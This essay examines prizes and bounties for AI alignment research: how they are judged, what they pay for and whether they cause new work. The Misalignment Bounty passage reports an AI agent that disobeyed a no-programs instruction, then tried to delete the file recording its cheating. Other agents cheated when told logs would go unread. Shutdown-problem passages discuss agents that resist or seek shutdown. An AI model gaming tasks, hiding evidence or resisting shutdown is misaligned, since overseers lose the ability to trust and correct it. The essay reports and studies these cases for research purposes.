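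I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here I(A; B | C) is how much one can still learn about A from B after learning C, and ε is the tolerated error. One person's rolls give no information about the other's if the bias is already known, and they add only a little to what the other's rolls show about the bias.

In the stricter sense, which they call deterministic, each person must also be able to work out the latent almost exactly from their own rolls:

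H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε, H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where H is the uncertainty that remains. The exact bias fails this test, because nobody can find its tenth decimal place from 500 rolls. A rounded bias may pass, but rounding too far breaks the first condition, because the two sets of rolls are then no longer nearly independent given the rounded value. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some latent meets the looser conditions with error ε, another meets the stricter ones with an error of about the same size.

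Even this rule left room for judgement. They would accept an error of 2ε or 3ε, but might have to decide whether to accept anything much larger. The bound had to hold for any ε, however large, and shrink to zero as ε did. They might also pay part of the $500 for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar results.

Nobody claimed the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in August 2025 and closed the offer. They wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject. Alfred and Jeremy had been about to try for the bounty, but when it closed they studied the proof instead and found a fatal flaw. With Lorell's help, they then showed that the error at the faulty step could grow without limit.

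A mistaken announcement had therefore turned away two competitors, who found the mistake only because they decided to read the proof anyway. The bounty didn't pay for that reading. At $50 an hour, $500 pays for ten hours, about half the time Alfred and Jeremy needed to find the flaw. A grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, supported Alfred's share of the work.

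They then tried to prove the conjecture and failed. But they searched by computer through small cases, in which each variable had two or three possible values, and never found one where the error in the stricter conditions was more than about 1.82 times the total error in the looser ones. This result made the conjecture more believable and suggested how tight the bound might be. It would have earned nothing under the original terms, because it was neither a proof nor a counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell published their new proof on August 11, 2026.

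The Alignment Research Center's bounty for matrix completion went wrong in another way. Question 1 was whether, given only some entries of a matrix, one can quickly tell if the rest could be filled in to make it positive semidefinite. The center wanted an algorithm whose running time grew only with the logarithm of the precision, so that ten times more precision would add only a little time. While the offer was open, the center wrote that it strongly suspected no such algorithm existed. It offered the prize for an easier version, but advised people not to start work.

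When it closed the contest, the Alignment Research Center guessed that a weaker result was possible, in which ten times more precision multiplies the running time by a fixed factor. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) later presented such solutions, in January 2024. The original terms did have one good safeguard, which was that a proof of impossibility would also have won. A competitor who came to suspect that the target couldn't be reached could therefore still try to win by proving it.

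### Letting a computer keep score

A computer can judge entries to the ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. A program must apply the rule to a new grid, and it is tested on puzzles its developers have never seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, which is about 77 times as many as the ELK contest received. One person spending two hours on each entry would need about 15 years to judge them.

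The best program solved 24% of the private puzzles, and the ARC Prize announced that the grand prize remained unclaimed. The five highest-scoring teams shared $50,000. A prize that is hard to win can still change what people work on. After the 2024 contest, the ARC Prize said its big surprise was how many well-funded start-ups changed their plans to work on the puzzles.

The organisers also gave prizes for papers, judged by people, and spent more on these than on prizes for scores. The top three papers alone received $75,000. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the $50,000 first prize for a very small network, with 7 million parameters. It solved 8% of the harder puzzles used in the 2025 contest. A program with that score on the private puzzles would have come fourth and won $5,000.

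The private puzzles also offer less protection than they used to. A model can't have memorised unpublished puzzles, but Chollet and his colleagues think that recent models have learned so much from similar public ones that their scores overstate their general ability. The team gave Google's Gemini 3 the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning the contest or colours, but its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the contest does. The team could not tell whether the developers had trained for the puzzles on purpose, or measure how much the training helped.

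The Alignment Research Center faces the same problem in its 2026 competition to estimate a random network's average output. The blogger jamesrahenry, who describes the contest from an entrant's point of view, gives its prize money as $50,000 in one phase and $100,000 in the next. A limit on computation stops entrants from running the network on enough random inputs, but they could still score well by adjusting constants until the estimates came out right. A fifth of the money in each phase is for the method that most improves understanding. In judging that prize, the Alignment Research Center says it is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model, none of which would show in the score.

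### A score for honesty

A funder could try to make ELK into a contest of this kind. It could simulate 10,000 scenes in the vault, secretly stage a theft behind a tampered camera in 500 of them, and offer $1 million for a reporter that answers correctly for 99% of the scenes. The funder would know the truth in every scene, so a computer could mark the answers.

A simple human simulator fails with a score of 95%, because it is right in the 9,500 ordinary scenes and wrong in the rest. But an entrant can train a reporter to imitate a person who knows every trick the organisers might stage. That reporter scores 100% and wins, but it still fails when the AI discovers a trick that no person understands. The organisers can't add such a trick to the test, because they would have to understand it to stage it. The contest to find a hidden trigger in a language model worked because entrants only had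 to find what the organisers had planted.

The center advised entrants to assume that a model rewarded on some measure will produce whatever scores best on it, and to ask whether that is what they wanted. The same advice applies to people who write contest rules. The center's first formal version of the no-coincidence conjecture failed this test, because a program that ignored the explanations could satisfy it.

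Mistakes also do more harm under a score like this than they did in the ELK contest. When the center overpaid for a weak proposal, it lost $5,000 to $20,000, and everyone could still read why the idea failed. A reporter that had mistakenly been awarded $1 million for honesty would look like a solution, and AI developers might rely on it.

Staged tests would still help reject bad entries without taking much of the experts' time. If they eliminated nine entries in ten, experts would have about 20 to try to break by hand instead of 197. But a computer can test only working programs, and the ELK entrants sent in written descriptions of training methods. The worrying cases also involve AI systems that understand far more than their overseers, and in 2022 nobody had such a system to test a reporter on.

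## Can judges pick the best work where no rule exists? Essay and research contests

The judges of the ELK contest could point to a counterexample when they rejected a proposal. In most essay and research contests, the judges have no such test and pay for the entries they think are best. An entrant can therefore win without being right if the judges think her entry is better than the others, and she can improve her chances by doing better work or by presenting it better. Such a contest is useful only to the extent that the judges can tell better work from better presentation.

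### Five hundred words on shutting down an AI

The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, asked for ideas on two problems. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a program trained on game levels where a coin always lies at the far end may learn to run to the far end and ignore the coin. The shutdown problem is how to build a capable system that lets people switch it off, which is part of a wider property called corrigibility, or accepting correction.

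The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. They mainly wanted to find promising people who had never worked on alignment. Entries were limited to 500 words, plus attachments. The organisers posted an old version of the rules by mistake. It gave 25% of the marks for understanding the problem, 50% for the ability to "articulate" how the proposal helped and 25% for articulating its limitations, so an entrant could have earned most of the marks by explaining a proposal well. The final judges may not have used these weights, because the organisers replaced this version when a reader noticed that it contradicted the website.

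The AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and in July 2023 announced seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. These totalled $66,000, or about $560 per entry. The organisers had reserved the advertised maximum for exceptional work, and the largest prize was about a sixth of it, so they were applying some absolute standard as well as ranking the entries.

Two of the four winners on the shutdown problem each proved a result. Maximilian Snyder received $11,000 for showing that two reasonable conditions on an agent conflict. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent must take the one with the higher expected score on its task. The second is that if one action gives a higher score than another both with a shutdown and without one, the agent must take it whatever the chances of shutdown, because otherwise it would be giving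 up some score to influence those chances. An example with four actions shows the conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score with shutdown | Score without | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D. The second requires it to prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences are circular, so any method of building an agent that accepts shutdown has to break one of the two conditions. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful because people can ask which condition any proposal gives up.

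The $16,000 prize went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher. His two theorems imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try either to stop people from pressing its shutdown button or to get them to press it. Thornley then looked for an assumption behind the theorems that a designer could drop, and chose completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone may have no preference between two jobs and still have none after one employer adds $100 to the salary, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would then choose the job with the higher salary. Thornley proposes agents that likewise have no preference between any two courses of events in which people press the button at different times. Such an agent still tries to do well given the time of shutdown, but has no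 reason to give anything up to change that time. To train it, developers would put it in the same environment repeatedly and reward it for dividing its choices evenly between early and late shutdowns.

The other two shutdown prizes were $6,000 each. Elliot Nelson won one for suggesting that shutdown could be made informative, so that an agent unsure of its goal might choose to shut down if it expected people to correct its beliefs and restart it. Richard Ngo, another judge, noted that this probably needs a way to find out what a powerful model believes, which is close to the problem the ELK contest left unsolved. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won the other for using language models to write tests of other language models. Perez had advised the organisers, so only his colleagues shared the money.

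The winners on goal misgeneralisation were more tentative. Thane Ruthenis received $11,000 for a framework to predict when a system will pursue something that usually leads to its training goal, just as people's love for their children usually leads to surviving descendants. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa received $6,000 for a plan to simplify an agent in stages until it is small enough to check exhaustively. Paul de Font-Reaulx received $5,000 for arguing that an AI system could predict human preferences by learning which things people value as a means to other things.

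John Wentworth, who judged the first and third of these, wrote that Ruthenis's proposal "itself isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. He found de Font-Reaulx's idea new and interesting, with little technical development. A reader then pointed to two papers by Yoav Shoham that had tried something similar. These two prizes paid mostly for understanding and interesting ideas. That makes sense for finding people, but a funder who wanted results would have spent $22,000 on this half of the contest without getting a method that anyone could use yet.

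Good presentation did not always decide the outcome, though. Thornley's entry won the largest prize even though Soares thought it should have been much more distilled. Of the winning theories, it also most clearly led to further work, since Thornley and several colleagues went on to train simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward of this kind. Other researchers have widely used the tests that Perez and his colleagues wrote, but those tests come from an experimental project with 154 datasets that probably didn't depend on a $6,000 prize. Later work based on the other five entries is harder to trace.

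### Who should be on the panel

The organisers initially named Soares, Wentworth, Ngo and Lauro Langosco as judges. Langosco was a doctoral student and first author on the first paper on goal misgeneralisation. A commenter, Jan, counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four. He thought they could judge the contest well, but that outsiders would conclude the field had hundreds of thousands of dollars and couldn't find one senior researcher to take its ideas seriously.

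Sam Bowman agreed. He expected the judging to be fair and thought the contest might produce good work, but he warned that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He thought the harm to the field's reputation would offset much of the benefit. Bowman was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, and acknowledged that it raised some of the same concerns. It reduced them with a more precise scoring scheme, a larger and more varied panel, and reviewers from outside the panel.

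The organisers replied that they had chosen judges for their ability to assess these problems, which few people had thought about seriously. They said the contest wasn't aimed mainly at established researchers, and none of the machine-learning researchers they had consulted had called it extremely weird. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel are better, other things being equal, but thought nobody had yet defined the problems well enough for precise criteria. Jan wasn't persuaded, and guessed more than 60% of his laboratory would react as he and Bowman had described.

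Both sides have a point, because judges rarely have both a reputation in the wider field and expertise in the problem. Outsiders trust judges with such a reputation, but in 2022 most of those people had never worked on the shutdown problem. They would have found it harder to recognise an old idea in new words, and so would have been easier to impress with good writing. Specialists are harder to fool, but they may share assumptions. Another commenter, who had worked on corrigibility himself, associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires an entire scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals. He considered the technical side mostly solved, listed papers that he thought had solved parts of it, and wanted essays on how to make companies use the methods. He offered to join the panel, and the contest might have had quite different winners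 if he had.

### Paying for arguments against one's own view

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on when AI would transform the world or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges, who were staff members, looked for essays that uncovered or clarified considerations that changed their beliefs. Open Philanthropy set no word limit but warned in the rules that essays over 5,000 words were harder to engage with.

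The contest drew 135 submissions and awarded $225,000 in six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. All six winners argued against expecting transformative AI soon or against some reason to fear it. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for an argument from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher than they were. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly stop being aligned as they become more capable. David Wheaton argued that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of learning to deceive their trainers by default.

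Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, more than any prize in the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament it had held in 2022. Nobody had submitted the tournament's results to the contest, but Schukraft called them the best recent challenge to the foundation's views.

Some readers took the results to mean that the foundation was becoming less worried about AI, and one was upset that this seemed to be happening just when the problem was most urgent. An organiser replied that the judges had asked for the best challenges to their views, so naturally the winners were more sceptical than the judges. He added that the entries, taken together, had not changed the judges' views very much. Another reader complained that outsiders couldn't tell which points the judges had found useful. He still stood by a rebuttal he had published to the interest-rate essay and didn't understand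 why the judges rated the essay so highly. He predicted that everyone's effort would be wasted.

A contest that doesn't change the funder's mind may still have been worth funding. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $100 million on AI, and a strong enough argument would lead it to a plan worth 10% more. That argument is worth $10 million, so $225,000 in prizes is justified if the contest has more than about a 2% chance of producing it. If no such argument appears, the foundation still learns something, because it offered people up to $50,000 to prove it wrong and nobody did. But the same thing would happen if the judges were hard to persuade. The foundation could have helped readers tell these explanations apart by asking each judge to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before and after reading each winning essay, and publishing the estimates.

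The prizes also paid for clear arguments. Schukraft explained that the judges sometimes liked a crisply argued essay even when they rejected its conclusion, because clear arguments are easier for others to engage with. Clarity matters less in a contest for training methods, since a clear description doesn't make a method work. Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners, which suggests an essay that won $50,000 may have been only slightly better than one that won nothing.

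### Entries that anyone can run again

In August and September 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, paid for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and it automated part of the judging (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). Each entrant supplied a prompt, a description and a sealed software environment. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment, a language model checked the logs for real misbehaviour, and people then examined the examples. Nine of the 295 submissions won prizes, one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

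The judges used eight criteria. Four concerned the behaviour, which had to be within the abilities of current or near-future systems, arise without a contrived prompt, respect real constraints and cause genuine harm. The other four concerned how the public would receive the example. It had to be new, pose a threat that non-experts could grasp, fit into two or three sentences and have "viral potential".

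The winning entry used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 255 moves with eight disks. The prompt told the agent to solve it without writing a program, but the agent wrote one anyway. The game detected this and created a file recording the cheating, which the agent then tried to delete. Anyone can check this by reading the public log or running the environment again.

People can still disagree about what the episode means. The prompt also told the agent that time and computing power were limited and to avoid overthinking, which might make a shortcut seem more acceptable. Two other winning entries asked an agent to guess a number and told it that the judges would read only its summary and generally not the logs, so it is hard to call the resulting cheating spontaneous. Turtayev and colleagues mark suggestive phrases like these in red and acknowledge that entrants could keep adjusting an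 entry until it met the criteria.

Turtayev and colleagues don't report how often the judges disagreed, so we can't tell how much the format reduced disagreement. It should have nearly eliminated disputes about what the agent did, but judges could still differ on whether an example was new, frightening or likely to spread. The nine prizes came to $3,750, or about $13 per submission. If a person spent 15 minutes on each submission, judging would have taken 74 hours, which at $50 an hour would cost about as much as the prizes.

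Some theoretical work can be submitted in a similar form. An entrant who claims that a training method fails could submit a small program in which it fails, and an entrant with a theorem could submit a proof that a computer can check. The judges would then only have to decide how much the result matters, which is often the hardest question for a theorem.

### One judge and a second opinion

Few of the contests held in 2026 concerned alignment theory. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, asked for essays on big questions about AI and received more than 600. *The Winning Essays for the Big Questions About AI* gives his reasons for choosing the three winners. He praised the first for its persuasive argument and concrete ideas. He chose the third for an unusual analogy between AI companies and Hong Kong's railway operator, which earns money from the property around its stations, although he didn't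 know what the equivalent would be for an AI company. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* gives the results of an essay prize from Manifund, the funding website. The judge had planned to choose three winners but liked the essays so much that he chose twelve.

FQxI (2025) set stricter rules for an essay competition whose winners it planned to announce in January 2026. At least two expert readers would score each eligible essay from 1 to 10 before a panel of expert judges considered it, and the organisers would hide entrants' names until the end. Two scores at least let an organiser see where readers disagree, and hiding names stops a weak essay from doing well because of its author's reputation.

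The closest successor to the shutdown contest is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which has a single judge, its manager Max Harms. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a fund with more than $100,000 for prizes and a similar sum for grants. Harms looks for good research on corrigibility himself, so nobody has to apply for a prize. He can't give money to himself, his family or his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, reports awards of $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers. He left out several of the field's best-known thinkers, including Soares and Wentworth, to favour people who were less well known. He calls the awards more ad hoc than he would like and asks readers not to take the exact sums too seriously.

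The first award he lists, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a way to modify nearly any goal so that the agent lets people change it, without making the agent worse at its task. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*. This mildly supports Harms's judgement, but it is one case, and he may have known about the acceptance when he chose the paper.

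Harms has also tested his own judgement, though on grant applications rather than prize entries. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* describes how he rated the applications as very promising, promising or not promising, then gave 93 of them to Anthropic's model Claude with a draft of his method and asked for ratings on the same scale. The ratings matched in 73% of cases. Harms points out that this is less impressive than it looks, because he had rejected about three-quarters of the applications, so rating every one "not promising" would have matched his ratings more often.

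Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in 21% of cases. Claude rejected roughly four in ten of the applications that Harms had liked. Harms looked again and concluded that he had misjudged about 13% of all the applications on first reading and that Claude had been right. His highest ratings were more reliable, since Claude didn't reject any application that he had rated very promising. Two human experts would probably disagree more often, because Claude was following Harms's method. The check took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and Harms did other things for much of that time.

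### Why more judges don't cure a taste for polish

Suppose a judge's score for each of 100 entries is its true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. On average, the best entry is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality, but the entry that a single judge ranks first is only about 1.8 above it. Averaging five judges' scores raises the second figure to about 2.3, because their errors partly cancel out.

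Suppose all judges also favour polished entries, polish affects scores as much as quality does, and polished entries are no better than others. One judge's favourite is then only about 1.4 standard deviations better than the mean. The figure is 1.7 for five judges and about 1.8 for a hundred, which is no higher than for one judge who ignores polish. A larger panel corrects for individual mistakes but not for a shared taste. A larger prize can make the problem worse, because it gives entrants more reason to spend time on presentation.

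Extra judges also add reading time. If each of five people had read all 135 Worldviews essays, at 20 minutes per 5,000-word essay, they would have needed 225 hours before discussing anything. At $100 an hour, that is $22,500, or a tenth of the prize money. The money would be well spent if the judges' errors were independent, but if the judges all thought alike, the foundation would do better to recruit one person with a different background.

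Peer judgement works best when a judge can check the central claim in the time available. Snyder's result depends on a few inequalities, so a reader can verify it in ten minutes even if he explains it badly. Judges can also do well when they only need to draw up a shortlist and someone will examine the finalists more closely, as an employer would before hiring a winner. Polish matters most in a short proposal whose value depends on work that nobody has done yet, because the judge has little to go on except how well the entrant explains it and whether the explanation sounds like the judge's own thinking. Harms worries about this too, because applicants can repeat his published views on corrigibility back to him.

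The ELK contest was less prone to this problem because its judges tried to break each proposal. A funder could do the same in an ordinary research contest by hiring an expert to look for a fatal flaw in each finalist's entry. At $1,000 a finalist, this would have added $7,000 to the cost of the shutdown and misgeneralisation prizes, and the expert might have found Shoham's papers before the judges chose the winners.

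## Who enters a prize, and would they have done the work anyway?

Even if judges always pick the best entry, the funder may be paying for work that would have appeared without the prize. The share of paid-for work that would not otherwise have happened is called additionality. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody can see what would have happened without the prize. The most useful evidence on it in alignment research comes from a small contest that ran four times in 2017 and 2018 and attracted fewer people each time.

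### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, a regular on the forum LessWrong, opened the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. Paul Christiano, who later started the Alignment Research Center, funded it. Entrants could submit technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment, and a blog post was enough. The organisers planned to award $5,000, but they received more than 40 entries and tripled the sum (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*).

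| Round | Open | Entries | Prizes | Minimum promised | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | Jan–Mar 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | July–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize paid $60,000 in 17 prizes. LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives a total of $50,000, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to $60,000.

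Some of the fall in entries may come from a change in counting. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants in the third round, each of whom could send several pieces, and asked for one entry per person in the fourth. They kept the fourth round open more than twice as long as any other because they thought two and a half months might be too short. Entries still fell from about 20 a month in the first round to fewer than two a month in the last.

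Meanwhile, the money paid per entry rose more than fivefold. Entrants couldn't know in advance how many rivals they would have, but after the third round anyone could see that 12 people had competed for $10,000. If people had been entering mainly for the money, those odds should have attracted more entrants.

Fourteen people won or shared the 17 prizes. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won three times and Alexander Turner twice. Their prizes, including one that Garrabrant shared, totalled $38,000. The organisers listed winners' employers or affiliations in the first two rounds, and only three of those 11 prizes, worth $5,000 out of $30,000, went to people who had none. After the second round, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted in its newsletter that one of its research fellows and two of its associates were among the five sets of winners. MIRI already paid its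 fellows to do this kind of work.

### Why the entries fell

Slepnev suggested ending the contest. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's final *Announcement*, he wrote that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but the organisers had little to offer and would have less as entries fell, which would reduce entries further. He also thought novelty drew many of the early entrants. Ten times the money might bring people back, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries.

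Wei Dai, who won a second prize in the last round, replied that nobody had tested larger sums enough to know. He thought there might be a tipping point at which a productive researcher could expect to make a living from prizes, especially if the funder paid whenever someone produced a good enough result instead of at fixed dates. He also doubted that entries would keep falling, since each remaining entrant would have a better chance of winning.

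Dai and Slepnev describe two opposing effects. Having fewer entrants improves each person's odds, which should attract people, but it also makes winning less of an honour, which should deter them. Over the first three rounds, the loss of honour, or some other discouragement, clearly outweighed the better odds. The small drop from 12 to 10 could mean that entries had levelled off, as Dai expected, but the last round took more than twice as long to collect its ten. It would have taken another round or two to find out whether entries had levelled off.

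Dai's tipping point would be expensive to reach. For ten people to earn an average of $100,000 a year from prizes, the funder would have to give away $1 million a year, about 20 times what the AI Alignment Prize paid. The same money would cover ten salaries. Prizes would be the better choice only if they selected better people or got more out of them, and by enough to make up for an unpredictable income, which might be $300,000 one year and nothing the next.

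Other readers blamed discouragement. One estimated that the first round had drawn about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research, and that many gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. This reader had felt similarly discouraged in the second round. Another came to think entering was pointless because the winners were mostly people with some standing who would have done the work anyway. A member of the team that runs LessWrong thought a winning entry would take a month, which a full-time job didn't allow. With a one-in-five chance of the largest prize, $7,500, that month would have earned $1,500 on average.

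Contest organisers in other fields have met the same problem. The US National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) describes a workshop where Philip Brookins, who studies contests, asked whether people who lose after investing a lot of time stop taking part. He suggested reimbursing some of the losers. Another speaker described a contest whose organisers invited losing entrants to advise the finalists. About 85% were interested, and more than 40% joined a competitor's team.

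The LessWrong team member defended the prize against the charge that it had rewarded insiders, arguing that if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, the first prizes will go to people who are already doing it. Equally able newcomers will put in the months of study they need only once they see that the prizes are continuing, which could take more than a year. The team member therefore thought that the organisers had stopped too early and that a funder should commit to several years of prizes at the start, but admitted that this would take a lot of money and trust. The argument also depends on a guess that such newcomers exist, which a four-round contest couldn't have tested.

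Slepnev instead concluded from the discussion that a prize for the best work was probably not the best use of the money, and that beginners needed small, gradual rewards, such as a flat subsidy for studying or mentoring. Others replied that mentors were already the scarcest people in the field and that money was unlikely to produce more.

### Paying for work already under way

According to the National Academies, Nesta, a British foundation that runs prizes, considers before opening a prize whether it will speed up progress or only reward past success. The AI Alignment Prize had no such test. In Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second *Announcement* (2018), the first prize of $5,000 went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on the ways an AI agent can end up pursuing the wrong goal. A reader objected that the prize hadn't caused the paper, since a 67-page paper must have been in progress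 before the contest opened. The next round accepted work posted up to three and a half months before the round was announced.

Christiano defended the award to Everitt and Hutter. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and refusing to pay them would only have left the money with him. He also thought a rule against paying for work already under way would backfire, because every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had made a difference, and nobody could then tell when it had. Another reader argued that the aim was to raise the standing of alignment research, and that the winners' reasons for doing the work didn't matter for that. Even the reader who had complained didn't want a formal rule against such awards.

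Christiano is probably right that a rule requiring additionality would invite pretence. But additionality affects what the funder gets for its money, even if no one can enforce it. In the earlier example, a $500,000 prize attracted five able researchers, each with a 20% chance of solving the problem, and the funder paid $336,000 on average for a 67% chance of a solution.

Suppose two of the five have salaries to work on the problem anyway. Without the prize, the chance of a solution would have been 36%. The prize adds 31 percentage points, so each additional solution costs the funder about $1.1 million instead of $500,000. If four have such salaries, each additional solution costs about $4.1 million.

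Self-selection makes this likely, because people whose employers pay for the attempt have almost no costs and will enter whatever the size of the prize, while a teaching assistant with the same ability may stay out. One proposal in the discussion was a separate prize, reduced by any salary, grant or other award the winner had already received for the work. That would have reduced most $5,000 prizes to nothing, but it would do little in the example, where a winner with a $50,000 salary would still receive $450,000 of a $500,000 prize.

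The LessWrong team member reviewed the awards and found no winner with a full-time project outside alignment. All of them either worked in the field or had financial support that left them free to enter. Turner replied that he had been doing research on designing molecules and finishing his coursework, and had spent five to ten hours a week of his spare time on alignment. He had developed the idea behind his first winning post for an application to an alignment research centre and extended it for a statistics course. His time on alignment was unpaid, but he would probably have done much of the work without the prize. The second post took him about 13 hours, including five spent making it look nice.

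Two winners said the prize had mattered. Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure can fail when people optimise for it. He had left the piece about a fifth written for months. He said he probably would not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it got him started on writing for the public. Kosoy thought the essay setting out the learning-theoretic agenda would probably not exist without the prize, or would have come much later. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, but an essay seemed suitable for this contest.

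Kosoy and Garrabrant had already been thinking about these subjects, and the prize changed whether they wrote their ideas down for others. That can matter a lot in a theoretical field, where unwritten ideas help nobody else. Kosoy's essay became the reference for a programme that has since attracted students, a $50,000 contest and at least one hired researcher. The essay won $7,500 and Garrabrant's post won $5,000, together about a fifth of everything the AI Alignment Prize paid.

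Winners who tell the organisers that the prize helped may be saying so partly out of politeness, and most winners didn't comment. Another participant in the discussion had considered writing more to compete but did no extra work, and a third agreed. Turner suggested surveying the applicants. A survey would have cost very little, and the organisers would have learned more from it than from the comments.

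Several people cared more about the attention than the money. One winner in the first round wrote that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than money, and Everitt agreed with another winner, John Maxwell, that recognition mattered more than money. A reader who started working on alignment because of the first round was sure money had nothing to do with it, and guessed that the prize had shown that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs.

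### Outsiders, medals and money

Better evidence on who enters comes from contests outside alignment. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies posted through InnoCentive, a website where anyone could submit a solution for a cash reward. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the judges didn't know who had sent in each solution. People whose expertise was further from the problem's field were more likely to win. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani considered further from the centre of the scientific establishment, also did better than men.

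This result is good evidence that an open prize can reach people a grant panel would overlook. Scientists in other fields probably wouldn't have worked on a chemical company's problem without the prize. But outsiders enter only when they think they have a chance, so the result doesn't mean that a random outsider does better than a specialist. The companies had also described their problems well enough for a stranger to start work, whereas Karnofsky expected entrants in the ELK contest to spend more than half their time learning the problem.

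Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause innovation. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) used nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries from the yearly competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. A society tends to offer prizes for whatever inventors are already excited about, so simply comparing prizes with patents would be misleading. But for part of the period the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so a type of machine could come up in a year when inventors had no special interest in it.

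Brunt and colleagues found that prizes increased both the number of competitors and patenting, and that the increase didn't come only from inventors switching from other subjects. Medals had a larger effect than cash. Their study is the strongest evidence that a prize can lead to work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But a gold medal probably helped manufacturers sell ploughs, and theorists have no product to sell. The nearest equivalent for a theorist may be getting an academic job, and a prize helps with that only if hiring committees have heard of it.

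Commercial value also explains the figures that defenders of prizes often quote. Challenge Works notes that teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for a private spacecraft. Kudymowa and her coauthors guess that large prizes typically attract two to ten times their value in private money. These ratios don't measure how much spending the prizes caused, because they include money that teams would have spent anyway. They also suggest that most competitors expected to earn their money from sources other than the prize.

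A famous prize can reduce its winners' later output. The Fields Medal goes every four years to mathematicians under 40. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared medallists with similarly accomplished contenders who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, after which the medallists wrote fewer papers, partly because they moved into unfamiliar subjects, where a paper takes longer. An alignment funder might welcome such moves if they were into alignment. But a "Nobel prize for AI safety" might not lead its winners to produce more of the work that won it.

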